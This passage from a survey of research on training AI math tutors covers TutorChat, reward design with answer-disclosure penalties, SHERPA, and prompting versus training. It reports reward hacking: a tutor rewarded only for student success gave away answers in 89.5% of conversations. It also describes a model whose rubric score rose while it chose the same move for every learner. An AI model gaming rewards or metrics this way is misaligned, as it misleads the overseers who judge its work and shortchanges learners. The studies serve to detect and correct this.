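Chevalier and colleagues did this with TutorChat, a set of 78,000 artificial tutoring dialogues and exams. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write these from the chapters of 1,685 LibreTexts textbooks, on subjects from physics to the humanities. In some dialogues, one copy of GPT-3.5 played the teacher and another played the student, while in others GPT-4 wrote both parts. Sometimes the student asked about a chapter that both could see, and sometimes only the teacher had the chapter and gave a lesson on it. The prompts also varied the characters, so one student might be bright and keen while another lost focus and asked about things the teacher had already covered.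 The researchers left the chapters used in TutorEval out of the training set.

The researchers then trained copies of Llemma 7B, a small model for mathematics and science, on different datasets. MetaMath contains maths problems with solutions, and UltraChat contains general conversations. MathMix combines MetaMath with TutorChat's science dialogues. GSM8K and MATH are both tests of problem solving, but MATH is much harder.

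| Training material | GSM8K | MATH | TutorEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 60.0% | 0% | 14.5% |
| UltraChat | 30.0% | 13.9% | 39.9% |
| TutorChat | 28.9% | 14.8% | 48.4% |
| MathMix | 55.9% | 21.7% | 50.5% |

The model trained only on maths problems scored best on GSM8K and by far the worst on TutorEval. It also scored zero on MATH, because it did not write its answers in a form that the marking program could read. Chevalier and colleagues say that it had over-fitted to GSM8K and was "unusable for other tasks". This suggests that its low TutorEval score came from narrow training that ruined it for general use, so the score is not strong evidence that getting better at mathematics makes a model worse at explaining.

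The comparison between UltraChat and TutorChat is fairer because both produced models that could hold a conversation. The two models solved about the same number of problems, but the one trained on TutorChat scored 8.5 points higher on TutorEval, so explanations can improve without any improvement in solving. One small model can also gain both abilities, since the model trained on MathMix nearly matched the maths-only model on GSM8K and had the best TutorEval score.

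GPT-4 wrote part of TutorChat and also graded TutorEval, so it may have given higher scores to models that had learned its style. The MathMix model did often copy that style. But 16 of the 17 human experts also rated its replies above those of the UltraChat model, so a bias toward its own style in GPT-4's grading can't explain the whole difference.

### Why weak students made better training partners

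On TutorEval, training on dialogues with weak students helped mainly with misleading questions, probably because it gave the model practice at correcting people. The choice of student mattered little on ordinary questions, perhaps because dialogues with strong students also contain plenty of explanations.

The researchers also processed the two kinds of dialogue differently, which may explain part of the gap on misleading questions. In dialogues where GPT-4 portrayed a strong student, they trained the model on the student's messages as well as the teacher's. The model may have learned to sound like a confident student, which would not help it correct a student who is confident but wrong.

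The artificial teachers also made mistakes. In a published dialogue about matrices, the student correctly works out the expression λ² − 5λ + 6. The teacher replies "Almost there, but be careful", then accepts the same expression. A model trained on many exchanges like this could learn to cast doubt on correct work.

TutorChat also helped less with restraint than with explanation. The MathMix model appears in MathTutorBench as ScienceTutor, and with the brief prompt the scoring model rated its messages above the real teacher's only 37% of the time. This is unsurprising, since most TutorChat prompts describe the teacher as someone who explains a chapter.

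### Rewarding solved problems

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high one. What a tutor learns therefore depends on what the reward counts. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5 7B by having it tutor a simulated student in mathematics. The reward for each conversation was

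R = s − λ(1 − a)

Here s is the share of the student's attempts at the problem after the conversation that are correct, and a is 1 if every judge model accepts the teaching and 0 if any rejects it. The researchers choose the size of the penalty, λ.

Suppose one tutor tells the student with the sledge problem that the answer is 10 joules, and the student repeats it every time, so s is 1. Another tutor asks which part of the pull moves the sledge forward, and the student then gets the answer right in six attempts out of ten. Without a penalty, the first tutor earns 1 and the second earns 0.6. If λ is 1.5 and a judge rejects the first tutor's reply, that tutor earns −0.5, while the second still earns 0.6.

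The table shows how much the student's success rate rose after the conversation, and how often the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success | Answer disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before tutor training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
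| Qwen2.5 72B, no tutor training | 38.7 points | 61.0% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Rewarding only solved problems tripled how often the tutor gave away the answer, because that was the easiest way to make the student succeed. With the penalty set at λ = 1.5, the trained tutor gave away far fewer answers than the original model, and its students still improved more. LearnLM almost never gave away the answer, but its students hardly improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it holds back too much when a student needs direct help.

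This kind of training only slightly reduced the model's ability to solve problems. One version with a strict penalty scored 86.1% on GSM8K, down from 86.8% before training. Training the same model to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted lowered its score to 79.5%. Adak and colleagues describe an earlier study in which training on student–tutor dialogues also made a model less factual and worse at reasoning. The trade-off in MathTutorBench may therefore come from how developers trained particular tutors rather than from a basic conflict between solving and teaching.

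*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the shortcut altogether. During training, a checker stops any message that contains the final answer before it reaches the simulated student. Some of the students also accept only one kind of help, such as an explanation of what went wrong in the last attempt or a breakdown of the problem into parts. The tutor, Qwen3 8B, has to infer from the replies what each student needs, and it is rewarded for the student's improvement.

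After training, its average teaching score on MathTutorBench rose from 52.5% to 79.2%, while its solving score barely changed, from 92.1% to 93.2%. But its score for finding the step where a student first went wrong fell from 37.1% to 30.3%. The higher teaching average obscures this decline, which matters because a teacher who asks good questions about the wrong step may not help much.

Both studies used simulated students and tested them on the problem they had just discussed. A real student might forget the method within a week or be unable to use it on a different problem. The results show how rewards shape a tutor's behaviour, but they don't measure how much real students learn.

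### A separate skill or a default style

Models might solve problems well but tutor badly for either of two reasons. Tutoring may be a separate skill that doesn't improve with general ability. Stronger models would then tutor no better than weaker ones until someone trained them to, and prompting them to tutor would help little. Or models may already be able to tutor but answer directly because developers have trained them to be helpful assistants. In that case, a good prompt should immediately make a large difference, and equally capable models could behave very differently by default.

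Several results support default style as the explanation. When the prompt described good tutoring, GPT-4o's score on MathTutorBench rose from 50% to 82%, and Xu and colleagues' Qwen3 8B rose from 33.1% to 74.0% before they had trained it. In TutorMoments, the guided prompt raised every model's scores. *SIT-Eval* (2026) tested tutors with minimal and full instructions, and the two best results came from models with full instructions. The wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also fits this explanation, since both are strong models.

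But instructions do not always work. The detailed prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math's score only from 6% to 7%. Qwen2.5 72B was told to act as a tutor but gave away 61% of solutions, twice the rate of the 7-billion-parameter version. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a maths benchmark with images, GPT-5 scored 0.72 for insight into the problem but 0.30 for adapting to the student. It often ignored instructions about tone and level of detail and went back to its usual style. Training helped even when the model already had the detailed prompt, raising Qwen3 8B's score from 74.0% to 90.3%.

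Results on how well models understand students fit the separate-skill explanation better. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a model had to predict which wrong option students would choose most often. A version that reasoned at length was right 40.2% of the time, and the ordinary version 47.9%. Long reasoning usually helps with hard problems, but it may have led the model away from the simple slip most students make.

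*MUSE* (2026), a study of programming tutors, found a similar limit to changing a tutor's style. Three models were 12 to 20 percentage points more likely to support a student's correct idea when they began by asking for the student's approach. But when the student's reasoning was wrong, asking first did not ensure that the models would build on what the student had said. Training on suitable examples made them better at this.

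The two explanations therefore seem to apply to different parts of tutoring. A capable general model often withholds the answer and asks questions when told to, so much of its tendency to give answers away is probably a default style. Models improve less reliably at working out what a particular student has misunderstood and deciding when to help. In TutorMoments, Claude Opus 4.8 challenged students much more often when given the guided prompt, but it did not vary its mix of moves between struggling students and those ready to move on any more than before.

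Google's LearnLM combines the two approaches. According to Lee and colleagues, its developers treated teaching as a form of instruction following and added teaching examples to its training so that it would behave as instructed in a prompt. A teacher can therefore ask for hints in one lesson and full explanations in another, while a student who types only a question into an ordinary chatbot gets its default behavior.

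Training can also make the problem harder to see. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a corrected model's overall score went up even though it chose the same option for every learner at one of the scored decisions. A rubric that marks each move separately can't detect this repetition, because the same hint may score well each time and still be wrong for half the class.
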